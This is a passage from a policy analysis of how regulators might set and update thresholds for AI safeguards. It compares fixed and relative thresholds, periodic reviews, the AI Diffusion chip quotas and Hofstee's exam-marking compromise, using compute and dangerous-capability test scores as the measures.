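The regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a model must be for safeguards to be worth having even when a more capable model is already freely available. This ceiling makes more sense for filters on a popular chatbot than for protection against theft, because the chatbot's users may never switch to an open model.

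### Fixed numbers with regular reviews

Regulators can also set a fixed number and review it regularly. The AI Diffusion rule did this with its chip quotas, which limited how much computing power approved companies could install in each of many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted these companies to stay about 12 months behind the size of cluster (a group of linked chips) needed to train the most advanced models. It forecast how clusters would grow and published a number for every quarter through 2027, instead of writing "12 months behind" into the quota. The quota rose eightfold over that period, and officials would review the quotas for later years annually.

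Companies could therefore plan ahead, and no competitor could move the quota by building a larger cluster. But the quota depended on an accurate forecast. If clusters grow threefold a year, a quota meant to be 12 months behind the leading ones would be almost 20 months behind if they turned out twice as large as expected, and little more than 4 months behind if they turned out half as large.

A review also makes somebody responsible for raising the threshold. Under an automatic rule, the threshold can rise for years without anybody deciding that the new level is safe. A reviewer has to propose the change and can give reasons, and others can object. This only helps if the reviewers examine what models at the new level can do. If they just raise the threshold until it covers a convenient number of models, it becomes a relative threshold that moves in steps.

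AI needs more frequent reviews than nursing, where the American boards hold one every three years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP grows from 7 at the end of 2025 to 81 three years later, and more than triples in the first year. Even an annual review could be too slow if a developer released a much more capable model just after it, so regulators might need to hold an extra one whenever a new model did much better than any before it.

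The table compares the combinations.

| Rule | Error it prevents | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold with a ceiling | Ignoring a dangerous model because others are further ahead | Below the ceiling, the threshold can still rise too far |
| Relative threshold with a floor | Regulating harmless models because they are the best | Above the floor, the threshold can still rise too far |
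| Fixed threshold with an exemption for models weaker than the best open one | Guarding a model when a better one is free | The threshold rises with open models, however dangerous they are |
| Fixed threshold with regular reviews | Changes that nobody has decided on | The number can be wrong until the next review |
| Hofstee rule | Very large changes in either the threshold or the count | The threshold rises whenever there are more large models |

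### From compute to dangerous capability

All these rules could use scores on tests of dangerous skills instead of compute. Floors, ceilings and reviews would work in much the same way. Hofstee's method would not, because it relies on judgments about how many models it is acceptable to regulate, and that number need not correspond to an acceptable risk.

Suppose 200 models could help a novice make a pathogen, and regulators will accept at most 150 models above the threshold. A Hofstee rule would leave at least 50 of these dangerous models below the threshold. The number of failures in an examination matters in itself, because a country needs doctors and pupils need certificates, but the number of regulated models matters mainly because it affects the regulators' workload. Regulators could reasonably use the rule to choose which models to inspect first. However, developers apply most safeguards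 themselves, so a shortage of inspectors does not justify exempting a dangerous model from those safeguards.

There are also too few models, and too many of them are versions of one another. One person among 300 candidates moves the failure curve by a third of a percentage point, while one model among the 15 or so new ones near the frontier each year moves it by almost 7 points. Consider a rule that requires safeguards for the best 20% of models. With ten models, it covers the best two. If the developer of the best one then releases five more equally capable versions of it, there are 15 models and the rule covers three. Those three are all versions of the best model, so the rule leaves out the other three versions and the model that used to be second.

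A developer can also change the reference group deliberately and without help, whereas students would have to agree among themselves to lower a relative pass mark. If the threshold is the score of the best open-weight model, a company whose closed model scores 60 can escape the safeguards by publishing an open model that scores 61. It would reduce its own duties by making dangerous help more widely available. A fixed ceiling on the threshold limits how much a company can gain this way, and freezing the reference group at a set date prevents it.

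Hofstee's reason for compromise, that examiners can't tell a hard paper from weak candidates, is also weaker for AI. An old AI model can take a new test unchanged if its developer has kept it, whereas human candidates change from one year to the next. Suppose three old models scored 40, 55 and 70 on last year's test of dangerous skills and score 30, 45 and 60 on a new one. The new test is 10 marks harder for all three, so a threshold of 65 should become 55. The regulators use the old models to measure the new test's difficulty, as the Leeds researchers used shared questions, and the threshold still represents the same level of ability.

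New models may have seen an old test's questions during training, unless the questions were never published. An old model may also score higher on a retest because researchers have found better ways to draw out its abilities. In that case, they underestimated the model the first time, and regulators should check whether the original threshold relied on the lower score.
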